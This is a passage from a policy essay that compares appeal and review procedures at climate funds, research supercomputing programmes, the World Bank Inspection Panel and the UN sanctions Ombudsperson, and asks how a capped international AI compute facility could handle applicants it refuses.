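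The Green Climate Fund's Board seems to refuse few of the projects it votes on. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance, counts 336 active projects by October 2025 and 50 approvals during that year. At its 2017 meeting in Cairo, the Board approved eleven projects and did not approve two. Staff and technical experts assess proposals before the Board sees them, so many weak ones presumably never reach a vote. A country whose proposal stalls at that stage has no Board refusal to contest. Applicants to a compute facility would likewise have no refusal to appeal if its staff could leave applications pending or persuade applicants to withdraw them.

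A proponent can also resubmit a rejected project instead of going to the Mechanism. After the Board turned down Paraguay's project, its co-chair said the proponent could do either. Paraguay does not appear on the Mechanism's list, and Argentina withdrew its request so that it could revise its project. For a country that wants the money more than a ruling, changing the proposal may be quicker than proving that the Fund broke a rule.

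Other explanations are plausible but lack direct evidence. Governments may not want to accuse a Board that will soon vote on their next proposal. An accredited entity with other projects before the Fund could have the same worry, and the country cannot file without its commitment. Some countries may lack the staff to write a legal argument in 60 days, or may doubt that members who have just voted no would change their minds because of a recommendation. A low number of requests is therefore poor evidence that the countries thought their refusals were fair. Interviews with refused countries that did not file would help show which of these explanations matters most.

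## Researchers refused by supercomputers and AI companies

If the Green Climate Fund rejects a university's project, the university needs its government to ask for a review. Researchers who want time on a public supercomputer can usually apply in their own names and deal directly with the programme if it turns them down. These programmes mostly judge scientific quality and technical fit. A pooled compute facility could copy much of how they handle ordinary refusals, but they are a less useful model for refusals based on danger.

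The Gateway route to Britain's AI Research Resource, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, gives researchers up to 10,000 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work). On chips like the H100 running at 40% of capacity, that is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, slightly above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require international approval. One member of staff gives each application a "light touch review" against three criteria: its use of AI, its expected benefits and its fit with government priorities. None of the criteria covers how someone could misuse the resulting model.

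### ACCESS allows appeals against cuts

ACCESS allocates time on American research computers, many of which the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds. Small requests usually take about two weeks. The largest go to a committee of volunteer experts that meets twice a year. Its members write reviews, discuss each proposal and recommend how much time to award. The applicant receives the reviews.

An applicant then has four weeks to appeal and may argue that the reviews were incorrect or unfair. This is a merits review, which the Green Climate Fund does not offer. However, only applicants who received less time than they requested, or whose reviewers asked for more information, can appeal. Anyone rejected outright has to revise the proposal and submit it in the next round, so they may wait half a year for a second review, whereas applicants who appeal can get one within weeks.

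The same reviewers consider the appeal where possible, and they have two weeks to respond. If at least one of them favours increasing the award, the programme's Allocations Coordinator decides whether to do so. Using the same reviewers is fast because they already know the proposal, and it may work well when they have misread a benchmark. It works less well when the applicant complains that they were unfair. ACCESS bars reviewers from judging proposals from their own institutions, former students and recent collaborators, but not from considering appeals against their own reviews.

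The most useful rule for a pooled facility applies before any appeal and requires the committee to ignore how many hours are available. Staff and machine operators make any cuts for lack of capacity afterwards. If the screeners in the virus example had to record a recommendation before anyone looked at the booking calendar, a review body could see whether they had wanted to approve the job.

The limit on appeals probably harms few people now, because outright refusals of large requests are rare. ACCESS's *Announcements* (2025) reports that the programme received 91 large proposals and awarded time to 90 projects, apparently in a single round in 2024. The average project got 90% of what it requested. A facility under a global cap would probably refuse more requests, and if only reduced awards could be appealed, applicants refused outright, who have the most to lose, would have no appeal.

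An approved project can still be refused computer time. Smaller projects receive credits, which the researcher exchanges for time on a particular computer, and its operator can decline the exchange. The appeal procedure covers only the committee's decisions, not the operator's. A pooled facility with machines in several countries could have the same gap if its central staff approved a workload and the host refused to run it.

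### Applying again

Elsewhere, a refused researcher's usual option is to submit another application.

| Programme | Who decides | Usual wait | Next opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, largest requests | Staff and machine operators, after an expert committee's recommendation | About two months from the deadline | A revised proposal in the next twice-yearly round |
| US National AI Research Resource Pilot | Peer reviewers, then a committee that matches projects to resources | Up to three months | A new proposal at any time |
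| UK AI Research Resource, Gateway route | Staff of UKRI or the business department | About one month | A new application at any time |
| EuroHPC, AI for science | Technical and scientific reviewers assess proposals | About one month from the deadline | A later deadline, usually within about two months |
| EuroHPC, largest requests | The Governing Board, after expert review | About six months from the deadline | A later deadline, normally two a year |

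In Britain, staff sort Gateway applications into three tiers. They allocate computing time to the top tier first and then to some of the middle tier. If there is too little time for the whole top tier, they allocate it partly at random. First-time users get priority. UKRI does not automatically reconsider unsuccessful applications, but it sets no limit on how many a researcher may submit. The published rules for the route mention neither feedback nor an appeal, so a refused applicant would have to use UKRI's general complaints procedures.

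A lottery is a fair way to share scarce hours among equally good projects, and it reduces the influence of reviewers' preferences. But a facility could easily refuse an applicant on other grounds and claim they were not drawn. A pooled facility that used a lottery would need to record who entered each draw, so that a review body could confirm that the university in the virus example had been included.

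The American AI pilot's advice to applicants, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), warns that proposals often fail because the requested hours do not follow from the planned experiments. One weak example requests 18,000 node hours on machines with four GPUs per node, but justifies this with earlier experiments that used 1,000 or 2,000 GPU hours. An applicant refused for that reason can correct the calculation and reapply. Someone who wants to test a method first can request a smaller start-up allocation, which takes about two weeks.

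EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, sets minimum scores for proposals to its AI calls. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU (2024), two experts score each proposal out of five for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality of its plan. A proposal needs at least three on each criterion and ten in total. One that falls short gets no computing time, even if machines are idle. The centre that runs the computer can also reject a job as technically unworkable.

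EuroHPC applicants receive their results by email. Guerreiro (2024), in *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls*, advises applicants to take the committee's comments into account, which implies that at least some receive them. The slides list 289 successful proposals, and their country figures add up to 427 submissions, a success rate of about 68%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the submissions may include proposals still under review.

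The EuroHPC JU call details advise applicants rejected for administrative errors to correct them and resubmit, but do not mention an appeal. Neither does EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, which refers applicants to the programme's Terms of Reference and Access Policy. A refused researcher should look in those two documents for any internal right of review. According to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a guide from a Czech supercomputing centre, companies can get a small allocation in a few working days, whereas the largest scientific requests take six months. Decisions published by EuroHPC JU (2026) confirm that its Governing Board formally approves the proposals selected for these largest allocations. An appeal to staff might be of little use once the board has voted.

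The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) could award only 31% of the GPU capacity that researchers requested in its annual competition. Researchers who win nothing can still run jobs on the same machines at lower priority when there is room. This fallback works because Canada is rationing hours, and a capped facility could not easily match it. If a facility refused a workload because it thought the workload was dangerous, letting it run on spare chips would defeat the purpose.

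### Taking EuroHPC to court

EuroHPC also awards research grants, and applicants refused a grant have more formal rights. They can request an evaluation review under the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. According to EIT Manufacturing's *Appeal and Redress Policy* (2023), the review covers whether the evaluators followed the procedure and cannot reconsider their scores on merit.

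A biomedical computing consortium used that route after EuroHPC refused it a grant in August 2022. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Ninth Chamber)* (2026), EuroHPC sent the consortium the proposal's scores and the evaluators' comments. The proposal had received eight of fifteen points and needed ten.

The consortium asked for all the documents on the call. EuroHPC refused at first, then released some in full and others in part, including minutes of the assessment committee and evaluations of competing proposals. After reading them, the consortium added a claim of unequal treatment to its request for review. It could hardly have made that claim without seeing how other applicants were treated. EuroHPC rejected the request for review in April 2023, almost seven months after the consortium first filed it.

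Three of the consortium's eleven members then sued. EuroHPC argued that it had addressed its decisions to the coordinator, the University of Amsterdam, and that a small minority of members should not be able to challenge them. The General Court disagreed. Because the consortium had no legal personality, the court treated every member as an addressee, and it held that annulling the refusal would benefit all eleven. If a pooled facility followed this approach, one laboratory could contest the refusal of a joint project even if the project's lead partner did not want to.

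A researcher refused computing time might be able to bring a case in the same court, because allocating the Union's share of supercomputer time is one of EuroHPC's tasks. However, the consortium's case concerned money, and a court might treat computing time differently.

The delay would be a serious problem in either case. The judgment came in February 2026, almost three and a half years after the refusal. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for the same result would have fallen by about 98% in that time. A court might still correct a bad rule for later applicants, but it would be too slow for most AI experiments.

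### When a government list excludes a researcher

In 2025 ACCESS introduced restrictions unrelated to the quality of a proposal, after an NSF notice on research security issued that July. Researchers now need to be affiliated with an eligible organisation and have a matching email address, which excludes retired and self-employed people. If one project member's address doesn't match, no one on the team can submit new requests.

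On 1 October, ACCESS (2025) added that users must not be "associated with" anything on five US government lists. The lists cover state sponsors of terrorism, organisations subject to special export restrictions, Chinese companies that the US government links to the military or surveillance, and foreign institutions that the Defense Department considers a research security risk. ACCESS said it was closing the accounts of users with restricted associations. Individual computing centres can add their own restrictions.

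The ACCESS rules on foreign collaborators are unclear. One part of the policy requires that they not be "listed", whereas the October notice excludes anyone "associated with" the lists. A chemist employed by a listed university is not personally on any list but is plainly associated with one. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a chemist who left that university five years ago, or one who only publishes with its staff. The rules on location also conflict. The programme's September announcement required every user to have an American affiliation, but its frequently asked questions allow users from known organisations abroad.

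The ACCESS policies do not specify who would hear a challenge from an excluded researcher. The appeal described above covers only the review committee's decisions on proposals. The most promising contact is the Allocation Coordinator, whose job includes interpreting the policies. The coordinator might correct a mix-up between two people with the same name, or agree that a former employer does not count. But the coordinator does not control the lists, so an applicant who thinks their university was wrongly listed would have to raise that with the government department responsible.

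A researcher refused for a weak proposal can add a benchmark or cut the number of runs, but one excluded because of an employer may have nothing to change except their job. The project's leader may also drop that person so that the project can go ahead, and then nobody has much reason to contest the exclusion. If only the project leader could appeal, the excluded collaborator would have no remedy.

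The American programmes also require openness. ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work, and the AI pilot expects researchers to share their results. Openness helps to justify free access to public machines, but a pooled facility could not adopt the rule unchanged. A laboratory studying how to detect engineered viruses may have good reasons to keep some results secret, and under a cap it might have nowhere else to run the work.

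### When an AI company is involved in the decision

AI companies already take part in allocating public resources. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the providers in the American pilot, and Michael and Middelkoop explain that every provider has a representative on the committee that matches approved projects to resources. The committee can change the amount of computing or the service that an applicant gets. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the other partners.

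That protection does not extend to a researcher who wants to use a company's model. One of the pilot's suggested uses is testing existing models for security and trust. If a team wanted to look for flaws in a company's model through the pilot, the company might see the team's plans, and it would also have a seat on the committee matching the project to a resource. A pooled facility that borrowed experts from leading developers would face the same conflict, but it could exclude them from cases involving their employers' products or competitors.

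In vetted-access programmes, a company gives approved users AI capabilities that it restricts for the public, such as detailed help with virology or with finding software flaws. These programmes are closer to the screening a pooled facility would do, because the reviewer has to decide whether the applicant is trustworthy and whether the work is too dangerous.

A private company can generally refuse a customer without giving a reason, so a refused virologist's recourse depends largely on what the company's terms promise. An invitation to reapply is of little use if the virologist does not know whether the refusal was due to the experiment, the laboratory's security or a mistaken identity. If the company promised to say which of these was the problem and to have a second person check it, the virologist could respond without being told which details of the experiment had alarmed the reviewer.

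## The World Bank Inspection Panel and complaints of broken rules

The World Bank lends governments money for public projects such as roads, dams and power lines. People who think one of these projects has harmed them, or soon will, can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. The Panel investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies and whether the breach caused the harm. Only groups of people affected by a project can complain, so a government that was refused a loan cannot. The Green Climate Fund's review is therefore a closer model for who could appeal a refusal. The Panel is more useful as a model of how outsiders can check whether an international body follows its published rules.

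If a pooled compute facility copied the Panel's rules unchanged, people living near a virus laboratory could complain about a workload the facility had approved, but the university in the virus example could not complain about its refusal. Letting refused applicants file would not be enough, because under the current rules, set out in the *2025 Accountability Resolution* (World Bank, 2025), the Panel measures harm against what would have happened without the project and disregards "unfulfilled expectations" that leave people no worse off. A refused university is in exactly the position it would have been in without its workload, so it has suffered no harm by this test. The facility's rules would also have to say that losing access counts as harm.

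### Why the Bank created the Panel

In the 1980s the Bank agreed to help fund the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, which would flood the homes of many thousands of people. After years of protest, the Bank commissioned an independent review, which concluded in 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. The Bank's Board of Executive Directors, which represents its member governments, created the Inspection Panel in September 1993. In *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger*, an article for the Bretton Woods Project, Dustin Schäfer of the campaign group Urgewald credits the movement against the Narmada dams with bringing about the Panel, and says the Bank's management and several governments never fully accepted it.

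The Panel has three members of different nationalities, each serving a single five-year term. Former Bank staff must wait two years before joining, and members can never work for the World Bank Group afterwards, so they have no reason to please the Bank in the hope of a later job. A compute facility would find a similar rule harder to adopt, because most qualified reviewers would not give up working for AI developers for a five-year post.

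### From complaint to action plan

A complaint must come from at least two people in the borrowing country, or from someone representing them. They must first have raised the problem with the Bank. Companies that lost a bid for a project contract cannot complain. The Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) let people describe the harm and what the Bank did or failed to do without naming the policy they think it broke, and leave the Panel to find the relevant rule. A country asking for a review at the Green Climate Fund must identify the rule itself. The Panel's approach would suit a researcher without a lawyer.

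| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Register the complaint or turn it away | Panel | 15 business days |
| Respond to the complaint | Bank management | 21 business days |
| Decide whether it is eligible and recommend for or against an investigation | Panel | 21 business days |
| Approve the recommendation | Board | 10 business days, unless a director asks for a discussion |
| Offer mediation and report the answer | Dispute Resolution Service | 30 business days |
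| Publish an investigation plan | Panel | 6 weeks |
| Investigate | Panel | 6 months, as a target |
| Propose an action plan | Bank management | 6 weeks |

Without mediation, these steps take about thirteen months, and the Board still has to meet after that. A failed mediation can add another eighteen months.

Registration is a basic check that the complaint is serious and that the project could plausibly have caused the harm. Management then has to take a position. It can present evidence that it followed the policies, admit serious failures and promise to correct them, or blame the borrower or other outside causes. A similar duty would have helped in the virus example by making the facility tell the reviewer early whether it stood by its explanation about the booking calendar.

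The Panel next confirms that the complaint meets six technical criteria, usually after visiting the area. It can still recommend against an investigation, for instance because management has offered a remedy that looks adequate.

The Panel needs the Board's authorisation to investigate. If the Panel recommends an investigation, the directors must authorise it without judging the merits of the complaint, and may discuss only the technical criteria. A government whose project is under scrutiny therefore cannot persuade the directors to block an investigation on the grounds that the complaint is weak. A compute facility whose board insisted on approving investigations could limit its board members in the same way.

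During an investigation, the Panel can question any staff member who may have information and see all relevant Bank records, but it needs the borrowing country's consent to inspect sites there. It then reports whether the Bank complied with its policies and whether a serious failure contributed to the harm. If the three members disagree, they set out both views in the report. This would also be a sensible practice for disputes about dangerous AI.

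The complainants receive a table of the findings before the Board meets. They can also read the full report at the Bank's nearest country office over two consecutive working days, after signing a confidentiality agreement, but they may not copy or photograph it. This lets them comment on management's proposed action plan before the report becomes public, which happens within two weeks of the Board considering it. A compute facility could use supervised reading to disclose reasons for a denial that are sensitive but not dangerous, such as another applicant's trade secrets. It would be a poor safeguard for dangerous information that a reader could remember, such as a fact about viruses.

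### What the Panel cannot order

The Panel cannot stop or delay a project, even while it investigates, but it can alert the Board and senior management if it comes across imminent or irreversible harm. It also cannot recommend remedies. Management writes the action plan, and the Board decides whether to approve it. The Panel may comment only on whether management consulted the complainants properly.

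The Office of the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which handles complaints about the Bank Group's private-sector investments, has wider powers. In a comparison by the Bank Information Center, an advocacy group, *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* notes that the CAO can recommend remedies, monitor whether management carries them out, and in some circumstances start an investigation without a complaint.

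A Panel-style finding would help a refused applicant less than a remand would, because the facility would only have to propose a response. It could promise to train its staff better and still give no computing time to a university whose complaint was proved right.

The Board also has the final say on what the Panel's rules mean. In 2025, the Boards of the Bank Group appointed the World Bank Group Task Force to study merging the Group's complaint bodies. The task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) describes recent disputes over which complaints the Panel could accept. Management challenged the Panel's reading of the rules in some cases, and the Board has used its authority to direct the Panel on the limits of its mandate.

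### The 2020 reforms and mediation

The Board approved reforms in March 2020 after more than two years of argument. In *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*, Edwards (2020) reports that many European and American directors wanted stronger accountability, while some borrowing countries that had faced investigations, such as India, were thought to have resisted giving the Panel more power.

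The resulting compromise gave people more time to complain. Previously they had to file before the loan closed or the Bank had paid out almost all the money; for projects approved from September 2020, they have until fifteen months after closing. The Panel also gained a limited power to check whether management had carried out its action plan, if the Board agrees case by case. The Panel now decides whether to recommend a check by answering eight yes-or-no questions about matters such as the urgency of the harm and the risk of retaliation. It recommends a review of documents if three to five answers are positive, and adds a site visit if six or more are.

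The largest addition was the Dispute Resolution Service, which helps complainants and the borrowing government negotiate a settlement. Bank management can attend only as an observer, and only if both sides agree. The talks can last a year, or eighteen months if both sides want an extension. If the talks fail, the Panel investigates without using anything disclosed only during them, so the parties can speak more freely.

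Complainants can reach mediation only after the Panel has recommended an investigation and the Board has approved it. Kristen Genovese of the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, whom Edwards interviewed, argued that making people first allege a serious violation defeats the purpose of settling disputes quickly. The World Bank Group Task Force also thinks the order is wrong, because by the time the service offers mediation, complainants know that the Panel sees grounds to investigate and may expect more from an investigation than from talks. In two cases the task force studied closely, the fixed deadline helped the parties agree but left some issues for months of further negotiation.

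A university willing to drop a dataset should likewise not have to accuse a compute facility of serious misconduct before anyone will discuss it. The facility would also have to take part in the discussion, since it controls the computing time.

The reforms put the new service and the Panel under one Accountability Mechanism, with a secretary who led the service and took over the Panel's administration. David Hunter, a law professor who had helped establish the Panel, warned that the secretary's control over the Panel's budget and staff could obstruct its work. In January 2025 the Board abolished the secretary's post and made the two units independent of each other. The Inspection Panel (2025) said the change was meant to improve independence and efficiency.

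### A complaint from Togo

One complaint, from Togo, concerned the West Africa Coastal Areas Resilience Investment Project, which is meant to protect the region's coast from erosion and flooding. The Panel registered the complaint in September 2021, investigated, and released a non-technical summary of its report on 22 March 2024.

Under the current time limits, a complaint that skips mediation should go from registration to a finished investigation in about eleven months. The Togo complaint took two and a half years to reach a published summary. Mediation does not seem to explain the difference, because the World Bank Group Task Force lists the case as an investigation only. But the task force rates the Panel's investigations as generally timely, so this case may have been unusually slow.

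The investigation led to an action plan, which means the Panel had found at least one breach for management to address. In the financial year ending in June 2025, the Panel recommended checking whether management had carried out the plan. The Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change* calls this the Panel's first such recommendation. In March 2026, four and a half years after registration, management was still carrying out the plan and the Panel was still verifying the work.

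The Togo case also shows how confusing a system with several complaint routes can be. The complainants did not generally understand how the Panel differed from the grievance service that the Bank's own management runs.

### How many complaints lead to an investigation

*The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*, a May 2026 article by Bradlow and Hunter, gives the number of complaints to the Inspection Panel as 186. The Panel's *Cases Receipt* page now lists 192, from 58 countries. The higher figure is probably more recent, since the page's charts extend into the financial year that began in July 2026. Of the 192 complaints, the Panel has registered 133. It has investigated 43, which is about 22% of all complaints and a third of those registered.

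Some of the other 149 cases are still in progress, and others ended because management offered a remedy or the parties settled, so not all of them failed. Results in new cases are still mixed. In April 2026 the Board approved the Panel's recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest project in Indonesia.

The Panel received eight complaints in the 2025 financial year, few for a bank that lends across the developing world. The World Bank Group Task Force found that the Panel handles fewer cases, relative to the size of the Bank's portfolio, than similar bodies at other development banks, and has more restrictive admission rules. Many people affected by a project also do not know that the Bank is paying for it, and borrowers do not have to tell them about the Panel. A compute facility could easily avoid this lack of awareness by explaining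 the right to a review in every refusal letter.

### The 2026 merger

On 8 June 2026 the Bank Group's Boards approved merging the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one body under a director general. The new body will report to the Boards, independently of management. The World Bank (2026) says this will make it simpler to complain and reduce fragmentation.

The best argument for merging the World Bank Group's three complaint bodies concerns projects that receive both public and private money from the Group. The World Bank Group Task Force cites the Nachtigal hydropower project in Cameroon, where the Dispute Resolution Service, the CAO and the African Development Bank's complaint body had to run one mediation under three sets of rules. The Bank Group has also combined the teams that manage environmental and social risks, so the same staff could have to answer to different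 complaint bodies depending on who financed a project. But the task force found no crisis in any of the Bank Group's three bodies, and a policy director at the advocacy group Accountability Counsel, quoted in *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, said integration was not strictly needed.

Bradlow and Hunter had proposed keeping a three-member panel to investigate breaches, with mediation in a separate office, because three people can resist pressure better than one. The Boards chose a single head and did not decide whether to keep a panel under that person. They also published the task force's final report only after voting, so outside groups could not check what had changed since the draft. According to the Bretton Woods Project, more than 50 organisations had by July asked the Board to give civil society a role in choosing the new head, as the CAO's policy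 has long required.

Events at the CAO made the question of independence more urgent. Dooley (2026), in *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance*, reports that the board of the Bank's private investment arm rejected the CAO's finding that a microfinance deal in Cambodia had violated safeguard policies. The head of the CAO then resigned. Two members of Accountability Counsel, writing in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026), call the board's decision unprecedented. Dabang (2026), in *Nigeria's Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office*, reports that Pam, the Panel's chair, was named acting head of the CAO until the merged body gets a permanent leader.

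The Bank promised "non-regression", meaning that the new policy should not weaken existing protections. Recruitment of the director general began in the summer. As of early December 2026, the Bank does not appear to have adopted the new policy, and the Panel continues to work under its 2025 rules until the Bank does.

### Testing a refusal against published rules

A compute facility could give its review body the Panel's central task of comparing what staff did with what the rules required. Suppose the rules required two biologists to examine any workload using virus data, and let staff refuse it on safety grounds only if at least one biologist identified a specific hazard. If the university's file contained a safety objection but no biologist's report, the reviewer could find a breach without deciding whether the model was dangerous. The facility could also tell the university about the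 breach without revealing anything useful for making a weapon.

A process for complaints about broken rules works only if the rules are specific. Applicants could almost never show that staff had broken a rule telling them to refuse any workload that posed "an unacceptable risk", because staff could refuse two similar jobs for opposite reasons and comply both times.

The Panel checks whether the Bank followed its formal policies and procedures, which the Bank defines to exclude guidance notes and good practice notes. A compute facility that adopted the same definition could also shield its real criteria from review by publishing a short, general rulebook and putting the thresholds its staff actually used in internal guidance. Its rules should therefore let the reviewer test a refusal against any document that staff relied on.

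Some of those documents may need to stay secret. An applicant who knew which combination of data and computing power triggered a refusal could design a harmful job to fall just below it. People who complain to the Panel need not cite a policy. A similar procedure could let an applicant challenge a decision under rules it had never seen, with the reviewer checking them on its behalf. But the reviewer might not notice that a harmless virus had been confused with a dangerous relative on a secret list, a mistake the university's biologists would probably spot at once.

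The procedure also would not help an applicant whom staff had refused by correctly applying a bad rule. The Panel may not advise on the merits of a Bank policy, and a compute reviewer with the same limits could not object to a threshold that was years out of date. If the facility's board could also interpret the rules, as the Bank's Board can, it might reinterpret a rule during a dispute in a way that made the refusal lawful. Requiring the board to publish its interpretations and apply them only to later applications would make that harder.

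## The UN sanctions Ombudsperson and review of secret information

A committee of the UN Security Council can freeze a person's assets and bar them from foreign travel without giving them a hearing. The committee, made up of the fifteen states on the Council, keeps a list of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida or ISIL (Islamic State). It adds names by consensus when a government proposes them. Every UN member then has to enforce the freeze, the travel ban and an arms embargo. Much of the evidence comes from intelligence services, which don't want to reveal how they got it.

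Someone on the sanctions list can ask an independent Ombudsperson to examine the case. The Ombudsperson has to judge whether that person is a threat, using secret information that belongs to governments, whereas the World Bank's Inspection Panel checks an institution against published rules. A review body would face much the same task as the Ombudsperson if a pooled compute facility refused a workload because of intelligence about the applicant. The comparison is weaker if the science itself is dangerous. An intelligence report may be safe to show someone once an informant's name is removed, but a paragraph on how to make a virus more infectious would still be dangerous with the names removed.

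### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman who denied financing terrorism. The European Union copied the listing into a regulation and froze his assets in Europe. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence, and at that time only a government could ask the committee to take a name off the list.

Kadi sued in the EU courts. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, because he could not answer the case against him and no court could examine it. The court had no jurisdiction over the Security Council's decision, but it could review the European regulation that carried it out. A university that was refused compute might use the same approach. National courts would probably have no power over a pooled compute facility, but in many countries they could review a domestic law that stopped the university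 from running the job anywhere else.

The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in July 2013. It found most of the reasons detailed enough for Kadi to answer. But once he denied them, the authorities had to support at least one with evidence, and they had produced none. If they could not safely show the evidence to Kadi, they had to show it to the court. The judges would then decide whether the secrecy was justified and how much weight to give to material he had been unable to answer.

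The 2008 judgment meant that European governments might have to disobey the Security Council to obey their own courts. In 2009 a Canadian judge added to the pressure by calling the committee's procedure a denial of basic legal remedies. That December the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson. The first Ombudsperson could gather information and set out the arguments but could not recommend a result, and any one committee member could still keep a name on the list.

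The Council removed both limits in June 2011. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Ombudsperson for Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee* (2011) records the office's view that the change was a significant step towards fairness and due process. Kadi petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him from the sanctions list in October 2012, nine months before his final victory in court.

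### From petition to decision

The Council last renewed the office's mandate in June 2024, through resolution 2734. The renewal lasts 36 months, and the Council intends to review the mandate by 17 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024).

Petitioners apply in their own names, directly or through a representative, and do not need a government's support. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, stresses this in his reports to the Council. His *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (2024) reports that 102 of the 111 petitions accepted by then came from individuals alone, and that lawyers had helped in 64. A government can separately ask the committee to remove someone, as OAG-ATA's *Procedures for Delisting*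 (2020), a guide from the Bahamas, explains. A refused researcher would be much better off under the Ombudsperson's rule than under the Green Climate Fund's, which lets only a country file.

After accepting a petition, the Ombudsperson has four months to collect information from governments, chiefly the designating state (the one that proposed listing the petitioner) and the petitioner's states of residence and nationality. The Ombudsperson can extend this period by two months, or shorten it if no designating state objects to removal.

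The dialogue phase comes next and lasts two months, which can again be extended by up to two more. The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, preferably in person, and asks them to respond to what governments have said, as far as those governments allow it to be disclosed. The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report with a recommendation and later presents it to the committee.

The five cases below took between twelve and a half and fourteen months. They come from Malanjum's September 2024 report and from Malanjum (2025), *Letter dated 28 March 2025 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*.

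| Case | Petition sent to committee | Report submitted | Report presented | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 26 March 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept on the list |
| 107 | 23 June 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 21 June 2024 | 23 August 2024 | Removed |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 20 July 2024 | 7 October 2024 | 7 October 2024 | Kept on the list |
| 109 | 28 December 2023 | 28 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 21 February 2025 | Removed |
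| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 7 March 2025 | Kept on the list |

In every case both phases ran for as long as the extensions allow, so a report normally takes the full ten months. Another eight to fourteen weeks passed before Malanjum could present it, partly because the UN has to translate each report into six languages and is short of money. Lifting an asset freeze is still worthwhile after fourteen months, but reversing a refusal to run an AI experiment may not be.

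### If the committee cannot agree

The most useful feature for a compute facility is the default outcome, meaning what happens if the political body above the reviewer cannot agree. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays there unless a committee member asks for its removal and the others agree. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. If they disagree, any member can have the question sent to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The sanctions continue while the Council decides, which it must do within another 60 days.

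The dates in the table fit this rule. The decisions to keep three people on the list each came on the day of the presentation, while the two removals came 60 and 63 days afterward.

Before 2011, one government could keep someone on the list by withholding its consent. A government that disagrees with the Ombudsperson must now persuade fourteen others or take the dispute to the Council. During the office's first ten years, the committee never overrode a recommendation to remove a name, and no member sent one to the Council. The Ombudsperson's recommendations therefore had almost the same effect as rulings, although they are not formally binding.

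Disagreement has the opposite effect in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, where a refusal stands if the United States and China cannot settle a dispute about it. At the Green Climate Fund, a recommendation has no effect unless the Board decides to act on it. Under the UN rule, a compute facility's member states would still make the final decision, but no single member could quietly block a rival's job.

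Facilities would have a serious reason to hesitate over the UN default, because nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model after someone has copied it. The UN committee can put a name back on the list if a removal proves to be a mistake, even if some of the money has gone by then. A facility might therefore use the default only for workloads below a certain size, or for jobs whose finished model would stay on its own machines.

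### Getting secrets from governments

The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to provide anything. By September 2024, the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, and one more for a single case. Each can settle in advance how a government will share material and how much of it may appear in the Ombudsperson's report. Malanjum prefers to sign them early because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate during a case.

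Some governments will share sensitive information only in person, so the Ombudsperson needs travel funds to obtain it. In one recent case, the funds did not arrive in time, and Malanjum had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and others, and meetings with officials. The committee agreed to a two-month extension, which the petitioner accepted. Malanjum did not think the extension had made the procedure unfair, but he warned against treating it as a precedent.

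Many governments send the Ombudsperson little or no information. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, describes 37 requests in six cases over about six months. Governments sent 21 replies containing information, and eight said they had none. Eighteen had not yet answered in the cases still open, and five never answered in the one case where the report was finished. In some cases, even designating states took what Malanjum calls a "hands-off" approach, often providing very little substantive information about the petition.

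A government's silence cannot automatically count against the petitioner. Malanjum reasons that silence may mean no information exists to justify keeping the person on the list. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, because the Ombudsperson is more likely to recommend removal if a government withholds its evidence, and the default rule then favors removal.

The same approach would let the reviewer disregard an objection in one of the worst situations a refused university could face, where a member state opposes its workload on security grounds and will not tell even the reviewer why. But the state might have good evidence and still decide that protecting its source mattered more than winning the case. In an asset freeze case, that decision lets a dangerous person regain access to money, while here it could allow a workload that produces a dangerous model. Member states would therefore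 probably want a way to delay the job while they tried to find a reviewer whom the intelligence service trusted.

Trust also depends on ordinary security. In March 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had still not moved to the secure premises that the UN's security department had recommended, although the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, had put temporary protections in place. Intelligence services would want better security from a compute reviewer who kept files on dangerous AI work.

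### The test and the reasons

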